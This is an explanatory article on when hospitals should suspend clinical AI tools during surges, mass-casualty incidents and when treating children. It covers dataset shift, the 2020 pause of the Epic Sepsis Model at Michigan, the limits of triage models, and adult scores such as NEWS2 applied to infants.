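# When to switch off clinical AI: mass-casualty incidents, children and other patients outside a tool's scope

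## What does it mean to suspend a clinical AI tool?

Clinical decision-support tools are programs that use data about a patient to give a clinician a score, an alert, a finding or a recommendation. Older tools apply fixed rules, such as a count of abnormal vital signs. Most newer ones use machine learning. A developer fits a statistical model to the records or images of past patients, and a hospital then runs the model on new patients. This works as long as the new patients, and the conditions in which the hospital treats them, resemble those in the past data.

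Two situations put the resemblance in doubt. The patient may be of a kind the developer left out, such as a child, or the hospital may be in a surge, a rise in the number of patients or the severity of their conditions that strains it over hours or weeks. The extreme case is a mass-casualty incident, which causes more casualties than local services can treat in the normal way. Suspending a tool means stopping its output from reaching clinicians, either automatically or because a person decides to. Suspension isn't obviously the safe choice, because the tool may still be doing some good and somebody has to do its work once it is off.

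### Four kinds of tool

A risk alert estimates how likely a patient is to develop a condition and notifies staff when the estimate passes a threshold. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the American health-records company Epic Systems, does this for sepsis, the organ failure that can follow an infection. It scores patients in the emergency department and on the wards from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's own figures for August 2025, which show 731 hospitals running the second version and more than 100 health care organisations still using the first.

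Worklist prioritisation changes the order in which clinicians get to cases. For example, software might check head scans for signs of bleeding and move suspect ones to the top of a radiologist's queue. An image-finding tool marks or measures something in the image. De Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, describe models that detect the cloudy patches typical of acute respiratory distress syndrome on chest X-rays and CT scans, and estimate how much of the lung they cover. The review also covers treatment recommendation models, which propose ventilator settings, such as the volume of each breath, as a patient's condition changes. The evidence for these models still comes largely from old records, with little testing on live patients.

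The effect of suspending a tool depends on how closely clinicians follow its output. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (2023), Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues asked 32 physicians in Vienna to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their charts, then showed them a computed figure and let them revise. The median revision went a third of the way towards the computed figure, although physicians kept their original estimate in 30% of cases. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the software at a median of 4 out of 10. A tool can therefore influence the decisions of clinicians who say they have little trust in it, and suspending it will change those decisions too.

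### Out of scope and out-of-distribution

A model's training distribution is the mix of ages, diagnoses, measurements and machines in the data it learned from, and how often each combination occurred. A case is out-of-distribution if it is statistically unlike that data. A tool's intended use is a written statement of the patients and purposes it is for. A case is out of scope if it falls outside that statement or outside the conditions in which anyone has validated the tool. The manufacturer writes the first version of the statement, but *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that a hospital's oversight body approve the eligible population and the prohibited uses before a tool goes live.

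The domain a system is designed for can differ from what its model has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with self-driving cars. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car designed for Europe. The domain does include rare European signs, but the model may never have learned them because the training images contained so few.

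A clinical AI tool's stated scope doesn't always match the range of patients well represented in its training data. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury built at two German hospitals using data only from patients aged 18 or older. A boy of seventeen and a half is outside the scope of such a model, though his blood pressure and laboratory results may resemble those of many young men in the training data. An adult whose heart lies on the right side of the chest is within the scope of an adult chest X-ray tool, but its training data may include hardly any similar patients. Infants are usually both outside an adult tool's scope and unlike the patients in its training data, and adult-trained tools tend to perform poorly on them.

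Neither boundary determines whether the model's answer is right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* with an image classifier and progressively brightened photographs. Accuracy was 94% on the originals and fell to 80%, 55% and 38% as brightness increased. After the first increase, the photographs already differed from the training data, but the classifier still got most of them right, and it had made some mistakes on the originals. Software that suspends a tool whenever a case looks unfamiliar will therefore discard some correct answers and let some wrong ones through.

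A tool's scope includes the circumstances in which it is used as well as the patients, so a mass-casualty incident can put it out of scope for everyone at once. Laxar and colleagues note that triage ordinarily ranks patients by priority, but in an acute shortage it may also decide who receives curative treatment and who receives only palliative care. Validating a score for ranking patients does not validate it for that decision, even if every patient is an adult the tool would normally cover.

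### Dataset shift

Sometimes the patients or the hospital change after the tool is in use. Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. If $x$ is the inputs (age, temperature, test results) and $y$ is the outcome (sepsis or no sepsis), three things can change: the distribution of the inputs, $p(x)$; how common the disease is, $p(y)$; and the chance of the disease in a patient with given inputs, $p(y \mid x)$.

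Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give hospital examples of dataset shift. In one, an urban hospital buys primary care practices in a rural area, which changes the mix of people on its wards. If patients with the same inputs are as likely to have the disease as before, only the mix of inputs has shifted. In another example, where the disease rate differs, a model for reading chest X-rays generalised poorly between hospitals with different pneumonia rates.

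Newer blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, changed the relation between inputs and outcome. Finlayson and colleagues explain in their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* that older versions of the test came back positive almost exclusively in heart attacks, while newer, more sensitive ones come back positive in a variety of conditions. A "positive" in the record is therefore less specific to heart attacks than it used to be.

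Real cases often don't fit into just one of the three categories. The supplement also describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care whose performance dropped suddenly when the hospital replaced its data-management software. The new software recorded the same measurements in a slightly different form. That looks like a change in the inputs, but it also meant that the relation the model had learned no longer held.

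Shift can also be slow and its effects modest. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* illustrates this with 100 intensive-care patients, of whom 11 have sepsis. A model fitted to data from 2008–2010 and applied in 2017–2019 missed one more of the 11 than it would have in the earlier period, and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. At the two German hospitals, Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found that predicted and observed risks drifted apart for sepsis and delirium, yet the models ranked patients as well as before and were no less useful for decisions. Evidence of shift is a reason to check a tool, but only evidence of worse decisions justifies switching it off.

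### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the disease, and it is what a nurse experiences as the tool being right or wrong. It depends on prevalence, the proportion of patients who have the disease:

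$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Take an imaginary tool with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and run it on 1,000 patients.

| Patients with the disease | Correct alerts | Missed cases | False alerts | All alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
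| 20 | 12 | 8 | 98 | 110 | 11% |
| 60 | 36 | 24 | 94 | 130 | 28% |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 80 | 200 | 60% |

Staff who judge the tool by how often its alerts are right would think it more than five times as good in the bottom row as in the top row, although the tool itself has not changed. In the bottom row it also misses ten times as many patients and interrupts staff nearly twice as often. A surge of sicker patients can have this effect, making each alert more likely to be right but the total number harder for staff to handle. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* makes the same point about the COVID-19 pandemic, noting that accurate alerts can still be disruptive when resources are short.

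The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in practice they vary between hospitals. Wong and colleagues set the Epic model's threshold at each of four American health systems so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases. Specificity then ranged from 83% at the University of Michigan to 96% at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. Positive predictive value was lower at Michigan (13%, against 20% at MetroHealth), even though sepsis was more than twice as common there (4.1% of the hospital visits analysed, against 1.8%). Michigan's lower specificity produced enough extra false alerts to outweigh the effect of its higher prevalence.

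A tool's measured performance also depends on whether it is evaluated per hospital stay or per score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined the same Epic model both ways. Evaluated once per stay, the model had a positive predictive value of 14.5% and an area under the curve of 0.86. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When every score was counted, the area under the curve was 0.62 and the positive predictive value was about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital that sets a limit for suspending a tool has to specify whether it applies per stay or per score.

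### How far a suspension reaches, and how hard it bites

The narrowest suspension affects one patient. Epic's sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour of a visit if no blood count has come back, so Wong and colleagues followed the developer's advice and discarded those scores. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases from the analysis, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria for sepsis within that window.

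A group suspension turns a tool off for a class of patients or data, such as everyone under 18 or every scan from a newly installed machine. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* describes a similar measure, "conditional suspension", which restricts a tool to defined contexts. The widest suspension stops the tool for the whole hospital, as the University of Michigan did when it paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020.

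At any of these levels, the hospital can take milder or more drastic steps. The mildest is to leave the output on the screen with a warning that the tool wasn't built for this patient or for conditions this week. The Vienna physicians' behavior gives some reason to doubt that a warning would stop the number beside it from influencing clinicians.

Changing the threshold changes the number of alerts, but the resulting missed cases or false alarms are predictable only if someone knows how the scores behave under the new conditions, which is a lot to assume. The cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If the right cut-off differs that much between hospitals, it may well differ between an ordinary month and a surge in the same hospital.

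Strictly, warnings and new thresholds are alternatives to suspension, because the tool's output still reaches the clinician. Substitution suspends one tool and starts another, such as a model for children or an earlier version of the same software. The four American health systems replaced Epic's first model with its second and changed nothing else in how staff worked. Returning to an earlier version can be harder. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* warns that links between a model and the electronic health record may complicate a rapid return, and that an abrupt change can itself disrupt care if clinicians have adapted to the newer version.

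Muting stops a tool's output while the model keeps running and recording, which is called shadow mode. The four health systems kept the old Epic model in shadow mode after switching to the new one, which let Wong and colleagues compare the two. A mute can also be brief. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts for eight hours after each one. The rule substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

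Blocking stops the model from running at all. For most purposes that is worse than muting, because the hospital loses the record it would use to judge when the tool is fit to return. Blocking makes more sense when the data feed is faulty and the record would be worthless anyway.

### Fallback and silent failure

The fallback is whatever replaces the tool during a suspension. A sepsis alert might be replaced by an older checklist of vital signs and blood results, an image-finding tool by a radiologist reading unaided, and ventilator advice by a fixed protocol. A reordered worklist reverts to order of arrival, or to the urgency the referring doctor wrote on the request. These all take staff time, which a surge uses up first. A hospital also cannot assume that its old way of working is still available. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both Epic models silently side by side, but could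 not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care.

A failure is silent if it gives the user no sign that anything is wrong. Machine learning models are prone to silent failure because they generally return an answer to any input. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that image-finding systems without a screening step may still produce probabilities for images unrelated to their task. Users also can't rely on the model's own confidence to fall. *VIDS-Seg* (2026), a paper on ultrasound of children's hearts, observes that no general mechanism makes standard uncertainty estimates rise when an input lies outside the training distribution.

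A silent failure that reassures clinicians is probably more dangerous than one that doesn't. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes how a sepsis model could give a low risk score just because clinicians had ordered few tests. Reassured by the score, the clinician then puts off ordering more, and the score stays low. A muted tool can mislead in much the same way. If somebody switches off sepsis alerts without telling the nurses who are used to them, the nurses will still take the absence of alerts as good news.

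## What goes wrong with these tools in a surge or a mass-casualty incident?

The best-documented suspension of a clinical AI tool in a surge happened at the University of Michigan in April 2020. Three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses said there were far too many. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, later said the alerts had reached levels that "felt untenable". His remarks appear in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an account from the university's health policy institute, IHPI.

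### Counting the alerts

Singh and several colleagues then checked the nurses' impression against alert data. Their study, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, covers Michigan and three other health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. Singh's team aligned the hospitals' data by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6, up to one per patient per day.

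| Week beginning (days from first case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients alerting |
|---|---|---|---|
| –21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the three weeks before the first case and the three weeks after it, the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, but the total number of alerts still rose by 43%. The rounded figures would imply a 52% rise in alerts, but the more precise shares, 9.4% and 20.5%, give approximately the reported 43%.

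The share rose partly because hospitals had fewer patients. They had cancelled planned operations to make room, and many of the patients who stayed away would probably never have set off an alert. Had alerts stayed at 953 a day, the drop to 6,634 patients would still have raised the share to 14%. That drop doesn't explain the other 410 alerts a day. The weekly figures also suggest that having fewer patients accounts for only part of the rise. In the two weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by 30% and alerts rose by 13%. Over the following three weeks, the number of patients hardly changed, but alerts rose by another 44%.

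### Wrong alerts or sicker patients?

In a July 2021 letter, Finlayson, Singh and colleagues called the extra alerts spurious and attributed them to dataset shift. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the fever that the model had learned to associate with sepsis was now often caused by another disease. In the 24-hospital study, published four months later, Singh and colleagues left that possibility open but pointed out that the remaining patients were also sicker on average. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died.

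These explanations call for different responses. If fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis, more of the alerts were wrong, and assigning extra nurses to answer them would only have wasted more time. Suspension makes sense until someone retrains the model or the patient mix returns to normal. If the patients were simply sicker, a larger share of the alerts may have been right, and switching them off removed correct warnings just as sepsis became more common. The problem in that case is a shortage of staff, so a higher threshold, or a small team that screens alerts before they reach the wards, would be a better first step than suspension.

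The number of alerts doesn't show which it was. To find out, someone would have to review the charts of a sample of patients flagged before and after the first case, and the 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy. The study also notes that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infection. An alert could correctly identify a COVID-19 patient whose organs were failing and still prompt the wrong treatment.

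Sicker patients may also make the model less accurate, even without a new disease. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, possibly because sepsis is hard to distinguish from patients' other conditions.

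The newer version of the model has the same weakness. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it silently at Mass General Brigham in Boston. Its area under the curve was 0.95 among patients whom triage nurses had rated less urgent and 0.74 among those needing immediate care. Sepsis occurred in 0.1% of the less urgent group and 18% of the immediate group. An alert in the immediate group is therefore more likely to be right, but the model is worse at identifying which of those patients have sepsis. A surge shifts the whole hospital's mix of patients toward the immediate group, so both explanations for Michigan's alerts are probably partly true.

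### What Michigan gave up

The hospital probably lost little by pausing, because the model was already weak before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports its performance on 38,455 Michigan hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The area under the curve was 0.63. The model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

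The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, which is about 17 a month, or one for every 38 stays it flagged. This is the most useful figure for deciding whether to suspend the model, but it is an upper limit on the benefit, since somebody still had to see the alert and act on it.

Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way gets credit for predicting what the clinician has already worked out. Singh thought Epic's definition had little clinical meaning, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

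The Michigan case is therefore weak evidence for switching off a good tool in a surge. It shows that a hospital can suspend a poor tool within weeks because nurses complained. The 24-hospital study did not measure patient outcomes during the pause.

Michigan later resumed the alerts. It was using the first version for live alerts before it moved to the second in November 2024, according to the four-system study by Wong and colleagues. The second version adds together many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Across the four systems, the area under the curve was 0.65–0.84 for the first version and 0.82–0.92 for the second. With both set to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was 7–14% for the first and 13–26% for the second.

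Dutta and colleagues silently tested their sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits. The model had an area under the curve of 0.89 on the sepsis definition they had used to train it. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, it caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients to find each one, which is still a heavy load for a ward short of nurses.

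Briefly silencing repeat alerts would reduce the load but may undo much of the benefit. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, which lowered the area under the curve, counted per score, from 0.62 to 0.53. Early false alarms had probably silenced later alerts that came closer to the onset of sepsis. All these tests of the second version took place between 2023 and 2025, when there was no surge like the first wave of COVID-19, so none of them shows how it would perform in one.

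### What a mass-casualty incident does to the inputs

COVID-19 filled hospitals over weeks, so a committee had time to meet, and most patients were identified and had records and blood tests. A bombing or a train crash can bring dozens of casualties within an hour. During such an event, nearly all the inputs to the second Epic model become less reliable at once. Dutta and colleagues list these inputs as age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication, procedures and previous use of the hospital.

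The patients differ from those on an ordinary day, when a fast heartbeat, low blood pressure and a high white cell count may well point to infection. After a crash, injury and blood loss can produce similar signs, so a sepsis model would probably raise many false alarms. A model designed for injuries is better suited, but it performs poorly on combinations of conditions that were rare in its training data. *Bridging Data Gaps in Emergency Care* (2025), by the NIGHTINGALE Consortium, gives the example of a pregnant woman with raised pressure in the skull. The consortium ran an EU-funded project to develop tools for first responders at mass-casualty incidents.

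The consortium also reports that age, medical history, vital signs and the response to treatment are often missing or incomplete, because responders are busy saving lives. Even when an ambulance crew monitors a casualty continuously, the equipment typically doesn't store the readings.

Missing data does the most harm when the software replaces it with a reassuring value. Dutta and colleagues treated a missing entry for oxygen delivery as room air. That is sensible when staff reliably record the oxygen they give, but in a mass-casualty incident a nurse may put an oxygen mask on a man with a crushed chest without recording it. If the monitor then shows an oxygen saturation of 96%, the model treats that as his level on room air, although it might be 85% without the mask. The consortium likewise warns that predictions get worse when a system fails to match a patient's readings with treatments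 such as oxygen or fluids.

Laboratory results also arrive late, including the blood count that the second Epic model needs in the first hour. Wong and colleagues note that a hospital's ability to get the count in time depends partly on patient volume and access to the laboratory. A mass-casualty incident raises patient volume and strains laboratory access.

When an unconscious patient arrives without identification, the hospital opens an empty temporary record, and a model that counts past diagnoses and admissions finds none. Unless its developers designed it to distinguish an unknown history from an empty one, it may score the patient as if he were healthy and had never needed a hospital. Staff may also write notes on paper and type them up hours later. Until they do, software that recalculates every 15 minutes will keep producing new scores from old data, and the screen may not show how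 old the data are.

Finally, there may be nobody free to answer the alerts. If staff can follow up only a fraction $a$ of them and can't tell in advance which are right, the share of cases they catch through the tool is

$$\text{effective sensitivity} = \text{sensitivity} \times a$$

The 24 hospitals averaged about 40 alerts a day each before COVID-19 and 57 three weeks after the first case. Staff who could answer at most 40 a day would answer 70% of 57, so a tool with a sensitivity of 60% would work like one with a sensitivity of 42%. In the first hours after a bombing, the share of alerts that staff answer, $a$, may be close to zero, and the tool would then keep interrupting staff while doing almost nothing for patients.

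### When triage changes its aim

Even with perfect data, a tool can give the wrong advice in a mass-casualty incident. Clinicians ordinarily treat the patient in most danger first, but when treatment is scarce they may try instead to save as many lives as possible. Laxar and colleagues note that most mass-casualty triage systems have a category for patients who are expected to recover only with a large amount of resources. Under ordinary rules, many of those patients would be among the first treated.

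Take three imaginary patients who need the same surgeon:

| Patient | Risk of death without surgery | Risk of death with surgery | Surgeon's hours needed | Lives saved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 75% | 5 | 0.04 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 15% | 5% | 1 | 0.10 |

The last column is the fall in risk divided by the hours. Ranking by danger puts A first, but ranking by lives saved per hour puts B first and A last, behind a patient who would probably survive without an operation. Five hours spent on A save 0.2 lives on average, while the same time spent on five patients like B saves 2.5.

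An ordinary risk model doesn't provide the numbers needed for this calculation. It was trained on patients who received ordinary care, so it estimates the risk of death with that care. It doesn't estimate the risk without surgery or account for how many surgeons are available. A high score might mean that the patient needs treatment quickly or that no available treatment will help. Clinicians who are used to the first meaning could send their only surgeon to patient A.

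The right order of treatment also changes as help arrives. In *Sudden-Onset Disaster Mass-Casualty Incident Response*, an expert panel convened for the NIGHTINGALE project agreed that staff should keep re-sorting casualties as people, supplies and space become available, instead of assigning each a fixed category at the start. A patient who had to wait at ten o'clock might be treated first at noon with the same vital signs.

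Small errors matter more when treatment is scarce. The physicians in Laxar and colleagues' Vienna experiment also decided which patients should go to intensive care and which should receive palliative care. A patient's chance of admission to intensive care rose steeply with the physicians' survival estimate, from 5% at an estimate of 30% to 50% at 51% and 95% at 71%. The computed figure moved their estimates by a median of only 4 percentage points, but near the middle of that range, a 4-point increase raises the chance of admission from 50% to about 64%. The experiment used paper charts and an unspecified shortage of beds, so the effect may differ on a real ward, but it suggests that a survival score with a modest bias could change who gets a bed.

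### When the outcome changes its meaning

Developers need an outcome for the model to predict, and they often choose something the hospital does, such as moving a patient to intensive care, because it is easy to find in the records. On an ordinary day, this is a reasonable stand-in for how sick the patient is. In a surge it also depends on whether there is a free bed:

$$P(\text{admitted} \mid x) = P(\text{needs intensive care} \mid x) \times P(\text{gets a bed} \mid \text{needs it}, x)$$

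Suppose 40% of patients with a certain set of readings need intensive care, and 95% of those who need it get a bed. A model trained on admissions learns to predict 38%. In a surge, only half of those who need intensive care get a bed, so 20% are admitted. The patients are as sick as before, but anyone who checks the model against admissions will conclude that its predictions are too high.

Retraining on records from the surge could make things worse. Suppose a hospital short of intensive care beds turned away its frailest patients. The new model would learn that frail patients rarely go to intensive care and would give them low scores. Clinicians who read a low score as low need would keep turning these patients away after the shortage ended. Deaths are harder to misrecord, but training the model to predict them would cause a similar problem, because a patient's chance of dying depends partly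 on whether a bed was available.

A surge can also distort recorded diagnoses. The definition of sepsis in Wong and colleagues' study requires that clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so it leaves out patients who never received treatment. If nobody has time to take cultures during an incident, sepsis will seem to disappear from the records. In a wave of COVID-19, doctors could instead create apparent cases by giving feverish patients antibiotics as a precaution. Even in normal conditions, the number of cases depends on the definition. Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under one standard definition and 2,366 under another, in the same set of hospital visits.

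### Real incidents, exercises and registries

Evidence from real incidents is scarce even for triage without AI. The NIGHTINGALE expert panel said researchers have validated triage systems mainly on the daily care of injured patients, in circumstances that are "totally different". The panel cited one exception, a study in which Delgado and colleagues calculated a triage system's accuracy from the victims of an actual incident. Germany doesn't keep a register of how many mass-casualty events it has each year, according to *A novel laypeople mass-casualty assessment algorithm*. Without a register, developers can't readily find the incidents, let alone the patients' readings.

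*Key performance indicators and benchmarks in MCI prehospital response using technological tools* describes the NIGHTINGALE project's toolkit, which combines wearable devices, sensors, phone applications, drones and AI prediction tools. The engineers had too little data from mass-casualty incidents to train the prediction tools, so they used hospital data, which the consortium says does not accurately reflect the condition of casualties in the field. In April 2025 the consortium still considered clinical validation essential and said AI for mass-casualty management was in its infancy, with few real-world case studies.

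One of its proposals is to train a large model on plentiful data from ordinary emergency care and then adjust it with a small amount of data from the target setting. This would reduce the data needed for training. It would help much less with testing, because a hospital would still want to know how the adjusted model performs on casualties from real incidents.

Other models are built on trauma registries, which record routine care. *Prehospital Injury Severity Estimate (PHISE) matches in-hospital trauma scores* uses 2019 data from more than 700 American hospitals to estimate how badly a patient is hurt before arrival. The paper also uses 2020 data to check whether the estimate held up during the pandemic. This is a useful test in a strained health system, but not in a sudden event such as a bombing, and the registry may overrepresent well-resourced hospitals. The outcome it predicts, a blood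 transfusion within four hours, also depends on whether blood is available. *On Scene Injury Severity Prediction (OSISP) model for trauma* draws on the Swedish trauma registry for 2013 to 2020, in which 47,357 of 75,602 entries met the inclusion criteria. This is a large sample, but it covers ordinary accidents and so provides little evidence of how the model would perform if forty happened at once.

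Exercises come closer to the conditions of an incident, though the casualties are actors or written cases. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* reports on a full-scale exercise at Heidelberg University Hospital, where staff sorted 91 simulated casualties without AI and put 75.4% in the right category. They judged the urgency too low for 11.6% of the most urgent cases and 10.1% of the next group, and too high for 2.9% of casualties. They took an average of 59 seconds to sort each casualty in the most urgent category, which leaves hardly any time for entering data into a computer.

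Computer simulations are cheaper but less demanding tests. The German study simulated 30 incidents with 20 virtual patients each to compare simple triage rules that don't use AI. Each written case gave the patient's vital signs, pain assessment, injury severity and state of consciousness, and experienced emergency physicians had agreed on the correct category. A tool that does well on such cases can sort casualties whose details are known, which is much easier than triage at a real incident.

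Some research on AI and mass casualties is about training staff rather than caring for patients. In *Can a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Be Used to Create Mass Casualty Incident Simulation Scenarios?*, Navarro, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) studied whether ChatGPT could write training scenarios for trauma teams. Good scenarios can help prepare staff, but they aren't evidence on whether a hospital should let the same software sort casualties.

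### The case for keeping AI on

The argument for AI in a disaster is that clinicians need help most when they have the most patients and the least time. *Digital First Responder* (2026), an article by Aaron Lai and Li-Lin Liang for INFORMS, the operations-research society, describes a 69-year-old man with a small cut on his head after an earthquake. He is walking around and helping others, so a clinician would probably rate him low priority. But he takes warfarin, a drug that prevents clotting, and he may be bleeding inside his skull. Software that read his medical records could warn the clinician in seconds and do the same for hundreds of other people.

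Human triage does leave room for improvement. The Heidelberg staff got about a quarter of their simulated casualties wrong. Even in ordinary conditions, 39% of the severely injured patients in the Swedish registry counted as undertriaged, meaning that they received a lower priority than their injuries warranted. With error rates this high, a tool doesn't have to be very good to help. Before switching one off because it makes mistakes, it would be reasonable to ask how many mistakes exhausted people make.

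Lai built a prototype from a language model and tested it on 100 cases from an emergency medicine handbook. The prototype chose the exact urgency level in 56% of cases, compared with 59% for humans, according to the article. It rated only two cases too low, so it must have rated 42 too high. The article justifies this on the grounds that a missed emergency is far worse than an unnecessary test. That may be right in an ordinary emergency department, but when there is one scanner and a queue of casualties, an unnecessary scan delays a necessary one. A tool that overrates four patients in ten would put many people who could have waited at the front of the queue. The handbook cases also came with a tidy description of each patient, which an overwhelmed hospital may not have.

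The warfarin example has the same limitation. The software can find the man's prescription only if the hospital has identified him and the software can access his records. He is conscious, so a clinician could also ask him what medicines he takes. A hidden history matters most when a patient is unconscious and alone, but the hospital may then be unable to identify him.

The case for AI is stronger in a slow surge than after a sudden incident. During the first wave of COVID-19, hospitals generally knew who their patients were and could still measure how well a tool worked. A more accurate sepsis model, with a few nurses assigned to screen its alerts, might have been worth keeping on at Michigan. After a sudden incident, tools that need less information about each patient are better candidates.

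Practitioners seem to want roughly that. Franc, Verde and colleagues surveyed 131 disaster-medicine experts over three rounds about which clinical problems they wanted AI to address (*Applications of Artificial Intelligence-Guided Clinical Decision Support in Disaster Medicine*, 2025). The experts proposed 539 ideas, which the researchers condensed into 47 statements. Five reached consensus in the last round, which 63 people completed: distributing patients within the hospital, estimating the size of the affected population, analysing vulnerability to hazards, acquiring and distributing resources, and planning transport routes. There was much less support for using AI in difficult treatment decisions. A survey of preferences can't show that AI would do any of these jobs well, but a poor transport route is easier to notice and correct than a poor decision about who gets the last intensive-care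 bed.

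## How well do tools built for adults work on children?

Most general hospitals treat children every day, and software bought for adults can end up being used on them. Tools built for adults usually do worse on children, and they do worst on those aged two and under. The drop in performance varies so much between tools that a child's age alone is a poor guide to whether the output is reliable.

### A healthy baby on an adult chart

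NEWS2, the early-warning score that hospitals across England use for adults, shows the problem even though it uses no machine learning. Staff give up to three points for each of six measurements, depending on how far it is from the adult norm, and add two points if the patient needs extra oxygen. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) recommends an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills when the total is 7 or more.

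An imaginary six-month-old has a pulse of 135, a breathing rate of 35 and a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures) of 85, all ordinary at that age. The table shows her scores under the adult ranges in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), first with these readings and then in respiratory failure, when she is too exhausted to keep breathing fast.

| Measurement | Adult range for 0 points | Healthy baby | Points | Exhausted baby | Points |
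|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 135 | 3 | 80 | 0 |
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 35 | 3 | 16 | 0 |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 85 | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| Total | | | 9 | | 3 |

The healthy baby's 9 points would trigger a call to the emergency team. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because she already scores the maximum on all three measurements. If she fell ill and her pulse rose to 190, her pulse score would stay the same. Close to cardiac arrest, her pulse and breathing would slow into the healthy adult range and her total would drop to 3. Drowsiness and low blood oxygen would add three points each, bringing her total back to 9, the same as when she was healthy.

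The Royal College rules out NEWS2 for anyone who is under 16 or pregnant, because childhood and pregnancy can change how the body responds to acute illness. *Evaluating risk*, part of the sepsis guidance from NICE, England's clinical guidelines body, also applies the score only from age 16. A nurse following the guidance would not use NEWS2 on a child, but software that calculates the score automatically could, unless somebody has programmed it to check the patient's age.

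A machine learning model often uses age as an input, but that doesn't necessarily protect children. Decision trees, like those in the second Epic sepsis model, sort patients using cut-offs learned from the training data. If the youngest patient in that data was 18, the model has no age cut-off below 18, and a six-month-old follows the same branches as an 18-year-old with the same readings.

Blood test results can also cause errors in a model built for adults. Creatinine, a waste product that shows how well the kidneys are working, might be 0.3 mg per decilitre in a healthy infant and 0.9 in a healthy adult. An infant whose level climbs from 0.3 to 0.8 may have serious kidney damage, even though 0.8 is normal for an adult.

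These examples show how a sepsis or deterioration model could fail on a child, but not how often it would. Imaging results can't be used to estimate that rate, because they concern anatomy and image quality, which a sepsis model doesn't depend on.

### Hearts, lungs and growing bones

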